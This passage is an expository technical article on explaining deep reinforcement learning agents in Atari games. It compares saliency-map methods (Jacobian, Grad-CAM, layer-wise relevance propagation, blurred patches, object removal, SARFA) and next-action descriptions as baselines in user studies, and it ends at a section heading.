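# Saliency maps and next-action descriptions as baselines for explaining Atari game agents

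## Atari agents, their goals and the explanation methods compared

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns to act by trial and error. The network and the rule that turns its output into actions together make up an *agent*. At each step, the agent receives an input from its environment, takes an action and gets back a number called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward over time. The resulting strategy exists only as a very large set of numerical weights, and a programmer cannot tell from inspecting them why the agent turned left.

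Explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain why agents act as they do. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) trace the recent interest in the field to the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Researchers who propose a new kind of explanation compare it with a *baseline*, an existing or deliberately simple explanation method. On Atari games the baselines are mostly *saliency maps*, images marking how strongly each part of the agent's input influences its output. Occasionally the baseline is a plain sentence stating the agent's next action. Researchers usually claim progress by showing that their method beats the baseline, which means little if the baseline was useless for the task or the test could not distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

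"Atari" here means the Arcade Learning Environment, a software package that runs more than 60 games for the Atari 2600 console. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues trained agents on these games with one algorithm, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), and reached superhuman scores without retuning it for each game. The games suit research on explanation because the input is an image, episodes are long, and many volunteers already know how to play.

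### What goes into the agent and what comes out

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player steers the yellow title character through a maze, eating dots while ghosts chase her. A few larger energy pills temporarily turn the ghosts blue, which lets her eat them.

The agent's *observation*, the input it receives at one step, is a reduced version of what a human player sees. Preprocessing usually turns each colour frame grey, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the four most recent frames. Stacking matters because a single frame shows a ghost's position but not its direction. None of the resulting 28,224 brightness values is labelled "ghost" or "pill", so the network has to pick out any objects it uses from the pixels.

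The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action for each observation. In a DQN the policy runs through *Q-values*. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total discounted future reward if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R_t+\gamma R_{t+1}+\gamma^2R_{t+2}+\cdots\big]$$

Here $s$ is the observation, $a$ the action, $R_{t+n}$ the reward $n$ steps from now, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the ways the game could continue. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as about 0.90 if it arrives in ten steps and about 0.37 if it arrives in a hundred. The network takes in one observation and returns a Q-value for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. During training, the algorithm repeatedly moves $Q(s,a)$ towards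 $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, which is the reward the agent just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next observation.

Q-values are awkward for explaining a decision because they combine how good the present situation is with how much better one action is than another. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found that their Pac-Man agent had Q-values around 1 in some situations and around 50 in others. Adding the same amount to every action's Q-value doesn't change the agent's move, so a part of the screen can shift the Q-values a great deal without affecting the choice. To separate the two components, Huber and colleagues also measure the *advantage*, which is the Q-value minus the value of the situation itself.

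Some Atari agents have separate outputs for choosing actions and for estimating future reward. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) explains Atari agents trained with PPO, an actor-critic training algorithm. The "actor" gives a probability for each action, and the "critic" gives one estimate of how much reward lies ahead. The probabilities are computed from raw scores $z_a$ with the softmax formula $p(a)=\exp(z_a)/\sum_b\exp(z_b)$. Adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they show only how the actions compare with each other. Zuo and colleagues point out that a game agent may rate its second choice only slightly below its first, whereas a well-trained image classifier usually gives the wrong labels probabilities near zero.

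### The reward function as a goal

In the studies that ask people about an agent's *goal*, the word means the reward function, the measure of success that the agent was trained to maximise. It does not imply that the agent has wishes or intentions. Atari agents normally learn from the game score. Huber and colleagues, for instance, used the change in score since the previous step, scaled so that the smallest possible reward was 1.

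A researcher can also leave the game alone and swap the reward function. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, did this with Ms. Pac-Man. They trained one DQN agent for 10 million steps on each of four goals:

- Eat Dots: +1 for each dot eaten.
- Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts: +1 for each energy pill and +1 for each blue ghost eaten.
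- Survive: +0.5 for each step without losing a life.
- Lose a Life: −0.5 for each step alive.

Survive and Lose a Life have rewards of opposite sign, which lead to different strategies. Suppose again that $\gamma=0.99$ (an illustrative value). A reward of 0.5 at every step forever is then worth $0.5/(1-0.99)=50$, so an agent trained to survive can lose up to 50 by touching a ghost. For Lose a Life, surviving forever is worth −50 and dying quickly is worth about −0.5. Towers and colleagues included this goal because it makes no sense to a human player, and someone debugging an agent needs to notice senseless behaviour as well as sensible behaviour.

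The researchers check people's answers about an agent's goal against the reward function used in training, but the agent may not be very good at pursuing that goal. Towers and colleagues watched their agents play and saw occasional moves that looked poor given the goal. Even a perfect description of such a move could point people towards the wrong goal.

The same move can also fit several goals. For example, Ms. Pac-Man might be at a junction, with a row of dots leading to an energy pill on the left and a ghost approaching from the right, and the agent moves left. An Eat Dots agent would do this to eat the dots, an Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts agent to eat the pill and then hunt ghosts, and a Survive agent to escape the ghost and gain the pill's protection. Only a Lose a Life agent would clearly have reason to turn right, so someone who knows only the screen and the move can rule out just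 one of the four goals.

### One decision or the whole policy

Milani and colleagues distinguish local from global explanations, as does Towers (2025) in the doctoral thesis *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*. A *local* explanation concerns the agent's output for one input, such as why it moves left on a particular screen. A *global* explanation concerns its behaviour across all inputs, such as what it generally does with its energy pills. Saliency maps are usually local, and a sentence stating the next action always is.

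Global explanations of a neural network are harder to get because nobody can write out the whole policy in readable form. One approach is to train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the agent, but Milani and colleagues warn that this explains the imitation rather than the original policy. Another approach is to pick out revealing moments of play. Amir and Amir's 2018 method, which several later Atari studies borrow from, scores each situation by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-value, $\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$. A large gap means that the choice of action matters a lot, and the method combines a varied selection of such moments into a summary.

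In their Ms. Pac-Man study, Towers and colleagues compared two other methods with the baselines. The Dataset Similarity Explanation (DSE) is a short video of what the agent did after a similar earlier observation. TRD Summarisation is a chart and a sentence that describe which rewards the agent expects over its next 40 steps. Both methods start from a single observation, but they are not purely local because they also cover a stretch of future play. Towers calls such explanations "temporal".

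The agent's goal is a global fact, since one reward function governed training on every screen. To name it from a saliency map, people must infer the purpose behind all the agent's decisions from just one. They may fail because the map is wrong about what drove that decision, or because the map is accurate but the decision doesn't reveal the goal. A low score alone doesn't distinguish the two. Towers and colleagues still have a decent reason for setting the task, because training optimises reward summed over an episode, and an explanation that covers only the next action leaves out what the action was for.

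### What a comparison with a baseline can show

The baseline is usually an earlier method that the new one is supposed to beat. Zuo and colleagues, for example, compare VisionMask, a trained network that draws a separate saliency map for each action, with five earlier methods. A win shows that the new method does better on that score, for those agents and with those settings, but not that either method is useful to anyone. The settings deserve more suspicion than they tend to get, because a badly tuned baseline is easy to beat. Before ranking existing saliency methods, Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of parameters and kept the best ones that could produce a map within three seconds.

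A baseline can also serve as a minimal control. The *Optimal Action Description* (OAD) is a sentence that states only the action the agent rates highest. If people who watch an elaborate video name the agent's goal no more often than people who read "the agent will move left", the video has added nothing for that task beyond what the action alone reveals. OAD cannot be used in a test where people predict the next action, because it gives them the answer. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, list this as a more general drawback, since such tests exclude every explanation that mentions the next action, even where mentioning it would help.

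Gyevnar and Towers also recommend a no-explanation control in every study, to check whether people do about as well as random guessing or lean towards certain answers. In some cases they allow a description of the next action to replace this control, but the description still gives people information about the agent, so it cannot establish what they would have answered from the screen alone. A true control can also show that an explanation does harm, which comparing explanations only with each other cannot do. When Puri and colleagues gave chess players different saliency maps to help with puzzles, players with one of the earlier kinds of map did worse than players with no map.

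The Ms. Pac-Man study had no group that saw only the screen, and instead compared accuracy with the 25% expected from random guessing among four goals. This baseline is sound for overall accuracy. Towers and colleagues produced an explanation of each of 20 screens for each of the four agents, which made 80 questions per method, and had every question answered equally often. Each screen therefore appeared equally often with each goal as the right answer, so someone who ignored the explanation and went by the screen would be right 25% of the time on average. A no-explanation group would have helped in interpreting accuracy on individual goals. If people tend to pick Survive when in doubt, they will do well on the Survive questions with any explanation or with none.

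### Which methods have served as baselines

*Explain Your Move* (Puri et al., 2020) introduced SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a saliency map that counts only changes specific to the chosen action. SARFA is *perturbation-based*, meaning that it alters one part of the observation at a time and measures how the output changes. It builds on a 2018 map by Greydanus and colleagues that blurs patches of the screen. One early alternative, by Iyer and colleagues, greys out whole objects.

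Huber's group ran two related user studies. The first, from 2021, combined saliency maps with summaries of an agent's play. The second, *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), generated altered screens on which the agent would have acted differently. Towers and colleagues published an earlier comparison, *Temporal Explanations of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, in 2024, and Towers's thesis includes it as a chapter. Most of the remaining entries in the table (Occlusion Sensitivity, LIME, RISE, Grad-CAM, Explainer) are methods first built for image classifiers and later applied to game agents.

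| Study | Baselines, or methods compared | Game | Type of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues, 2020 | Maps by Greydanus and colleagues and by Iyer and colleagues; no map | Chess puzzles | Players' accuracy and solving time |
| Huber and colleagues, 2021 (play summaries) | – | Pac-Man | User study; sanity checks |
| Huber and colleagues (benchmark) | Occlusion Sensitivity, LIME, RISE, the Greydanus map, SARFA | Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite, Breakout | Sanity checks and insertion, without human judges |
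| Huber and colleagues, 2023 (altered screens) | – | Pac-Man | People pick the rewards that matter most to the agent; satisfaction |
| Towers and colleagues, 2024 | Grad-CAM, the Greydanus map | Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest | User ratings and preferences |
| Towers and colleagues, 2025 | SARFA, OAD | Ms. Pac-Man | Goal identification; self-ratings |
| Zuo and colleagues | The Greydanus map, SARFA, Explainer, LIME, RISE | Enduro, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, and three non-Atari environments | Deletion, insertion, robustness and sparseness; a human study |

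The entries for Puri and colleagues and for the two user studies from Huber's group are based on descriptions in Towers and in the benchmark by Huber and colleagues. A dash means those descriptions name no comparison methods, though the studies may well have had some.

Every row that names its methods includes at least one perturbation-based saliency map, and the bare next action appears once. The types of score differ so much that a win in one row is weak evidence about the others. Only the benchmark was designed to rank existing methods. In the other rows with named baselines, the researchers who chose the baselines had also designed a competing method. This is normal in machine learning, but it is a reason to look closely at how they ran the older method.

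Practicality explains much of the repetition. A perturbation-based method needs nothing but the agent's inputs and outputs, so a researcher can apply it to any finished agent. Its rivals ask for more:

- Causal-model explanations, such as the one Madumal and colleagues tested on the strategy game StarCraft II in 2020, answer "why?" and "why not?" by following a graph of causes and effects. The nodes of the graph are named state variables, and someone has to supply them. Atari supplies pixels. Towers gives this as a reason for leaving the method out of the 2024 comparison, along with the amount of expert knowledge it requires.
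- Reward decomposition splits each Q-value into parts for different sources of reward, and needs an environment that reports those sources separately. Few do.
- Attention-based methods, as Zuo and colleagues note, train the explaining part together with the agent, so they cannot explain an agent that already exists.

Causal explanations are still possible on Atari. Lu and colleagues learned a causal model from the screens of Gopher and Ms. Pac-Man in 2024, though Towers doubts that the resulting images reveal much that ordinary saliency maps do not. The obstacle is mainly the work required, which is harder without existing code, and Towers found that very few papers in the field release theirs. So a method that beats SARFA on Ms. Pac-Man has beaten a baseline that was easy to run on pixels, which may not be the best explanation method anyone has devised.

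User studies are surprisingly rare for a field that aims to make agents understandable. Towers and colleagues cite a later and larger survey by Milani and the same co-authors, in which only 16 of 74 papers (22%) included one. In Towers's own review, the figure is 14 of 43 (32.6%), though the table behind it lists 44 papers, which barely changes the percentage. The two surveys selected their papers differently, so the difference between these percentages isn't evidence of a trend.

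The evidence is better for arcade games, but still limited. In Towers's table, 11 entries name Atari or an arcade game such as Breakout, Frogger or Pac-Man as the test environment, and 7 of those report a user study. The participants answered quite different questions, from which of two agents they trusted to which rewards an agent valued most.

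## Making a saliency map from gradients or from blurred patches

Researchers measure how strongly each part of the observation influences an agent's output in two main ways. They can use the network's weights to calculate how fast the output changes as each pixel changes, or they can alter part of the screen, rerun the network and measure how much the output changes. The first method takes little compute but requires access to the network's internals. A less common technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, also requires this access, but it divides the output among the pixels instead of differentiating it.

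### The Jacobian map

The simplest gradient method treats the network as roughly linear around the current observation $s_0$:

$$Q(s,a)\approx w^{\top}s+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

Each entry of $w$ is the rate at which the Q-value changes as one pixel in one of the four stacked frames gets brighter. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train the network, computes all 28,224 entries in one backward pass. These derivatives make up the *Jacobian*, and their absolute values form the map. Simonyan and colleagues introduced the technique for image classifiers in 2013.

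Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to Atari agents. Their duelling network splits into two streams after its convolutional layers, the early layers that scan the image for local patterns. One stream estimates the value $V(s)$ of the situation and the other the advantage $A(s,a)$ of each of the $N$ actions. The network then combines them:

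$$Q(s,a)=V(s)+\Big(A(s,a)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{a'}A(s,a')\Big)$$

The split allows a separate map for each stream, $|\nabla_s V(s)|$ and $|\nabla_s A(s,a^*)|$, where $a^*$ is the action with the highest advantage. In the driving game Enduro, the value map lit up along the road towards the horizon, where new cars appear, and on the score. The advantage map stayed mostly dark on an empty road and lit up when a car was directly ahead. Wang and colleagues argue that this is because steering only matters when a collision is close. This is plausible, though they illustrate it with just two moments of play.

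An ordinary DQN has no such split, so a Jacobian map of its Q-value mixes the two components, which can differ greatly in size. In the submarine game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found that the state value averaged about 15, while the gap in value between the best and second-best actions averaged about 0.04. A map of the Q-value may therefore mostly show what makes the situation promising and very little about why the agent chose this move.

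A derivative also describes only tiny changes. It measures the effect of making a ghost's pixels slightly brighter, which may have little to do with the effect of removing the ghost. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, add that following the gradient tends to lead towards frames that the game would never produce.

### Grad-CAM on a DQN

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues developed for image classifiers, differentiates the output with respect to a hidden layer rather than the pixels. A convolutional layer produces a set of *feature maps*, small grids that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. On a DQN the procedure runs as follows:

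1. Run the observation through the network and pick an output $y$, normally the Q-value of the chosen action.
2. Pick a convolutional layer, normally the last, and backpropagate from $y$ to its feature maps $F^k$.
3. Average the gradient over all $Z$ positions in each feature map to get that map's weight, $\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\partial y/\partial F^k_{ij}$.
4. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative values to zero: $L=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k\alpha_kF^k\big)$.
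5. Stretch the resulting grid to the size of the frame.

Step 4 makes sense for classifiers, where the user wants the evidence for a label, but it can be misleading in a game. Suppose the agent moves left because a ghost is coming from the right. A nearby ghost probably lowers the Q-value of every action, including "left". Grad-CAM removes regions that lower the chosen output, so it may leave the ghost dark even though the ghost is the reason for the move. Differentiating the advantage instead of the Q-value would at least remove the part common to all actions.

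The choice of layer determines how coarse the map is. The network that Wang and colleagues describe has the same three convolutional layers as the original DQN, which turn an 84 by 84 frame into grids of 20 by 20, 9 by 9 and 7 by 7. The last layer gives only 49 cells, each of which depends on a patch of 36 by 36 pixels. Each cell becomes a blob about 12 pixels wide when the grid is stretched over the frame, which is large enough to merge a ghost with the pill beside it. The first layer gives 400 cells that each depend on 8 by 8 pixels, so outlines are much sharper. However, the patterns it detects are usually simple, such as edges, and each pattern gets a single weight for the whole screen, so a map from this layer is likely to highlight maze walls everywhere.

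Grad-CAM also produces one map for the whole stack of frames, because the first layer has already merged them. A Jacobian map has separate values for each frame, which can help when the agent relies on movement.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. It starts with the output value, for instance a Q-value of 10, and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each neuron among the neurons that fed into it. One common version, the $z^+$ rule, divides it in proportion to positive contributions:

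$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{(a_jw_{jk})^+}{\sum_n(a_nw_{nk})^+}\,R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the relevance of a neuron in the later layer, $a_j$ is the activation of a neuron in the earlier layer, $w_{jk}$ is the weight between them, and $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. If a neuron has relevance 10 and its three inputs contributed 6, 3 and 1, those inputs receive relevance 6, 3 and 1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the original Q-value, and the strengths of maps from different moments can be compared.

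On Atari, the $z^+$ rule tends to highlight many pixels. *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) describes a more selective variant that keeps the $z^+$ rule in the fully connected layers after the convolutions. Between convolutional layers, each neuron passes all its relevance to the input that contributed most, so in the example above the first input would get 10 and the others nothing. The last step, from the first convolutional layer to the pixels, uses the $z^+$ rule again to recover fine detail. For a duelling network, Huber first divides the Q-value between the two streams in proportion to $V(s)$ and the mean-adjusted advantage, counting either as zero if it is negative.

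The resulting maps are easier to read. On a Pac-Man screen where the $z^+$ rule highlighted nearly every object, the selective rule highlighted mainly the player's surroundings. Huber also considers hiding all but the strongest values. Keeping the top 42 gave a similar map in Space Invaders, but the same cut-off hid the player's position in Pac-Man.

The dark areas on a selective map are harder to interpret. In Space Invaders, the $z^+$ map highlighted all the obstacles the player can shelter behind, while the selective map of the same moment left them dark. Huber takes the selective map to show that the agent pays no attention to the obstacles, and suggests that good play might not require them. But the selective rule keeps only the largest contribution at each neuron, so an obstacle would also come out dark if it contributed a fair amount to every neuron but was never the largest contributor.

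### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues found Jacobian maps of Atari agents generally poor, and proposed blurring patches of the screen instead. Covering a patch with a grey square is simpler, but the square adds colours and edges that the network may react to. In Pong, for example, blurring the area around the ball makes its position less certain without adding a new object to the screen.

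Their agents came from A3C, an actor-critic training algorithm, and had a memory of earlier frames, so each step's input was a single 80 by 80 frame. The procedure for a frame $I_t$ has four steps:

1. Make a copy $B(I_t)$ of the frame with a Gaussian blur of 3 pixels.
2. Centre a soft round mask $M(i,j)$ on the pixel $(i,j)$. The mask is strongest in the middle and fades with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
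3. Blend the original and the blurred copy, so that only the area under the mask changes ($\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication):
$$\Phi(I_t,i,j)=I_t\odot(1-M(i,j))+B(I_t)\odot M(i,j)$$
4. Run the network on the blended frame, with all earlier frames unaltered, and compare its outputs with the originals:
$$S_\pi(i,j)=\tfrac12\lVert \pi_u-\pi_u'\rVert^2,\qquad S_V(i,j)=\tfrac12\,(V-V')^2$$

In these formulas, $\pi_u$ is the actor's list of raw scores before the softmax, $V$ is the critic's estimate, and a prime marks the output for the blended frame. Greydanus and colleagues also tried the softmax probabilities, but the raw scores gave sharper maps. They repeat steps 2 to 4 at every fifth pixel in each direction, enlarge the resulting grid, and display the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red.

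Suppose an agent with three actions has raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and blurring a patch changes them to 1.4, 1.2 and 0.5. The actor's saliency for the patch is $\frac12(0.6^2+0.2^2)=0.2$. If blurring also lowers the critic's estimate from 8 to 7, the critic's saliency is 0.5. Squaring removes the sign, so a patch that raises an action's score and one that lowers it can be equally bright on the map.

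Gradient and blur methods are related. Greydanus and colleagues point out that when the blur alters the image only slightly, the change in output is approximately the gradient in the direction of the blur. The ordinary gradient covers every direction in which the pixels could change, while the blur restricts it to one that makes some visual sense.

However, the actor's formula can assign saliency to a patch even when blurring it leaves the action probabilities unchanged. For example, if blurring a patch raises all nine of a Ms. Pac-Man agent's raw scores by 1, the patch gets a saliency of 4.5. Huber and colleagues applied the method to a DQN by replacing the actor's scores with the full list of Q-values. The flaw matters more there because Q-values move together whenever the agent's prospects change. Puri and colleagues designed SARFA largely to filter out these shared changes.

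### Removing whole objects

Even a good blurred-patch map shows only regions, and the viewer has to work out which object in the region mattered. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, work with the objects themselves. They find them by template matching, which slides a small picture of, say, a ghost across the screen and records where it fits. They then paint over one object at a time in the background colour and compute

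$$w=Q(s,a)-Q(s_o,a)$$

where $s_o$ is the screen without the object. If the Q-value of moving left is 12, and it rises to 15 without a certain ghost, the ghost's saliency is −3 and it counts as a "bad" object for that action. A pill whose removal lowers the Q-value to 8 gets +4. Iyer and colleagues compare such a map with a Jacobian map for the same Ms. Pac-Man decision, and judge by eye that the object map is clearer.

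Signed scores are an advantage over the squared scores of Greydanus and colleagues, and a maze with one ghost missing looks far more like normal play than a maze with a blurred patch. But someone has to supply the templates, and the method can never mark anything without a template, such as the shape of a corridor, as salient.

Removing objects one at a time has another drawback, which also applies to blurring patches one at a time. If two energy pills are equally close and either would do, removing one barely changes the Q-value because the other is still there. Both pills may then look irrelevant, even though the agent would behave quite differently if both were gone.

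### Cost and settings

Grad-CAM and the Jacobian each take one forward and one backward pass per map. The blurred-patch method takes a forward pass for every position of the mask. An 84 by 84 frame sampled every 5 pixels has 17 positions in each direction, so one map needs $17\times17=289$ passes, plus one for the unaltered frame. The smaller frames that Greydanus and colleagues used need $16\times16=256$. The code notebook accompanying *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, 2017) calls the scoring routine separately for the actor and the critic, which doubles the computation, though a single set of passes could supply both maps. Object maps need far fewer passes. Iyer and colleagues count $2k$ for $k$ objects, and reusing the Q-value of the unaltered screen would reduce this to $k+1$.

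Huber's timings of the blurred-patch method on a DQN fit this arithmetic well. In this version, the radius of the blurred circle is also the spacing between positions, so halving the radius roughly quadruples the number of passes. The pass counts in the table follow from the frame size.

| Radius and spacing (pixels) | Forward passes | Measured time per map (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,056 | 22.84 |
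| 2 | 1,764 | 5.79 |
| 3 | 784 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 289 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 81 | 0.31 |

This works out to 3 to 4 milliseconds per altered frame. One second per map is fast enough for a study that shows people 20 screens, but a saliency video of one 2,000-frame episode, the length that Greydanus and colleagues examined, would take over half an hour.

A larger radius saves time but also changes what the map shows. Huber scored ten radii for *fidelity*, meaning how well a map matches what drives the agent's output, on a scale where 0 is the average of the ten. A radius of 2 scored 3.08, 7 scored −3.94, and 9 scored 0.68. The tuning used only ten Pac-Man screens, so some of this variation may be noise, but the scores hardly support choosing a radius by habit.

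| Choice | What it changes | How a bad choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mask size | The smallest detail the map can separate | If the mask is too large, neighbouring objects share one blob. If it is too small, the network still recognises the rest of the object, which stays dark |
| Spacing | How many positions the method tests | Small objects fade in and out as they move between tested positions |
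| Blur or blackout | Blur hardly affects evenly coloured areas. Blackout deletes objects on a black background but adds a dark patch on a light one | With blur, large plain objects light up only at their edges. With blackout, empty parts of a light background light up |
| Layer (Grad-CAM) | The coarseness of the grid and the kind of pattern | A late layer gives a few large blobs, an early one highlights outlines all over the screen |
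| Actor or critic | Whether the map concerns the choice of action or the reward ahead | A critic's map offered as the reason for a move highlights things like the score display |
| Rescaling for display | Whether brightness is comparable between moments | A moment when nothing matters looks as vivid as a near collision |

A viewer can spot some of these problems, such as giant blobs or glowing walls. But if an object stays dark because the mask was too small, the viewer can't tell it apart from one the agent ignores.

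### What Greydanus and colleagues read off their maps

Greydanus and colleagues tested their method on agents for which they partly knew what the saliency maps should show. They added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's most likely action, and trained agents to imitate the expert. Control agents had hint pixels with random values. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the difference was clear in the saliency maps for all three games they tried. This is good evidence that the maps can detect a strong dependence on one small region. The interpretations of ordinary agents are more speculative because the researchers had no known answer to check them against.

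In Pong, their agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. Greydanus and colleagues concluded from the saliency maps that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that exploits a fully predictable opponent. As the ball approached, the agent's own paddle was salient but the ball was not. After the winning shot, saliency centred on the ball. Before seeing the maps, the researchers had thought from watching the agent play that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

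That may be right, but the ball could also be dark because the method blurs only the newest frame. This agent has a memory, so it could be tracking the ball from earlier frames. When the researchers shrank the contents of the memory by 1%, the agent's output changed most just before the ball touched the paddle. They caution that any disturbance might matter most at that moment. A more direct test would be to change how the opponent moves and see whether the shot still works.

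In Space Invaders, they had been unsure whether the agent aimed at individual aliens or just fired into dense groups. The actor's map highlighted one alien before the agent shot at it, and the critic's map highlighted that alien once the shot was on its way. They interpreted this as the agent aiming and then anticipating the reward.

The researchers' interpretation of the Breakout maps concerns tunnelling, a strategy in which the player knocks a hole through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around above it and scores quickly. They expected possible tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. Instead, the critic's map was fairly inactive, then lit up at the far left of the wall 20 frames later and stayed lit for the next 70 frames. They describe this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019)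 tested claims of this sort about Atari agents and recommended using saliency maps to explore an agent's behaviour rather than to explain it.

Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to examine a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent. The maps highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts, which fitted the agent's failure to avoid the ghosts. This led the researchers to inspect the reward function, where they noticed that the agent received zero reward, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it.

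## SARFA, a saliency map for the chosen action

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) object that earlier perturbation-based maps highlight regions that change the value of any action, including regions that have little to do with the move the agent makes. SARFA also alters one part of the input at a time, but scores the change in output differently. The record of ICLR 2020, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, lists it under Gupta, Puri and colleagues (2020), and Towers cites it that way.

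### The complaint against earlier maps

SARFA grew out of an attempt to understand the moves of AlphaZero, a chess-playing agent. According to the researchers' web article, *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)* (2020), they found that existing saliency maps missed important pieces or highlighted irrelevant ones.

The main example is a position in which White moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. The move works because a white knight protects b6. Without the knight, the bishop move loses its value while White's other moves stay about as good as before, so the knight should be salient. White's queen plays no part in the trap. Removing it makes White's position much worse but affects all the remaining moves about equally. Removing a certain black pawn doesn't change the value of the bishop move but makes a different bishop move more attractive.

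Greydanus and colleagues add up the squared changes in all of the actor's outputs, so their map marks both the queen and the pawn. Iyer and colleagues use only the drop in the chosen action's Q-value, so their map leaves out the pawn but still marks the queen. Puri and colleagues wanted a map that would mark the knight but not the queen or the pawn.

### Specificity and relevance

Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action, $s$ the original observation and $s'$ the observation with one region altered. *Specificity* is the drop in the softmax probability of the chosen action:

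$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}},\qquad \Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

If altering a region lowers every Q-value by the same amount, the probabilities don't change and $\Delta p$ is zero. This is why SARFA doesn't highlight the white queen.

*Relevance* concerns the other actions. SARFA leaves out the chosen action and computes a second softmax over those that remain:

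$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b\neq\hat a}e^{Q(s,b)}}\qquad\text{for each } a\neq\hat a$$

It then compares this distribution before and after the alteration with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$D_{KL}=\sum_{a\neq\hat a}P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)},\qquad K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}$$

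$K$ is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing, and falls towards 0 as the alteration reshuffles them. The saliency of the region is the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

$$S=\frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a region needs both a large $\Delta p$ and a large $K$ to appear bright in the saliency map.

Anyone reimplementing SARFA should copy $P_{\text{rem}}$ from the original paper. Both Towers and Huber et al. print it with the chosen action's Q-value in the numerator, which would give every remaining action the same value. Huber et al. also swap the two distributions in $D_{KL}$, which gives somewhat different values. These may only be typos.

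Altering a region can make the chosen action more likely. $\Delta p$ is then negative, and the formula's harmonic mean no longer makes sense. Puri and colleagues define saliency as lying between 0 and 1, so a program has to set the saliency of such regions to zero or treat them separately.

On Atari, SARFA can use the same blurred patches as the older method, so it needs the same number of passes through the network. The extra arithmetic adds very little time. With patches of radius 5, Huber and colleagues measured 1.06 seconds per map for SARFA and 0.99 seconds for the squared-change formula.

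### Three regions, two rankings

Suppose a Ms. Pac-Man agent has Q-values of 2 for moving left, 1 for moving right and 0 for waiting. It moves left, and the softmax probability of that action is $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0)\approx0.665$.

Blurring region A changes the Q-values to (1, 1, 0). The probability of "left" falls to 0.422, so $\Delta p\approx0.243$. "Right" and "wait" keep their Q-values, so $D_{KL}=0$ and $K=1$. The saliency is $2\times0.243/1.243\approx0.39$.

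Blurring region B swaps the values of the two actions the agent didn't choose, giving (2, 0, 1), which leaves the probability of "Left" unchanged. Blurring region C lowers all three values by 1. The table also shows the scores from the two older formulas.

| Region | New Q-values (left, right, wait) | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA | Half squared change | Drop in Q-value of "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
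| A | 1, 1, 0 | 0.243 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 2, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.68 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

The half squared change ranks region C first and region A last, while SARFA marks only A. SARFA's ranking is clearly better for explaining why the agent went left, because A is the only region whose alteration puts that decision in doubt, by leaving "left" and "right" tied.

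A simpler fix would be to subtract the average Q-value before squaring. This would lower C's score to 0, but B would still score 1.0 and A only 0.33. So removing the effect of the situation's overall value is not enough to make a map specific to the chosen action.

### What SARFA leaves dark

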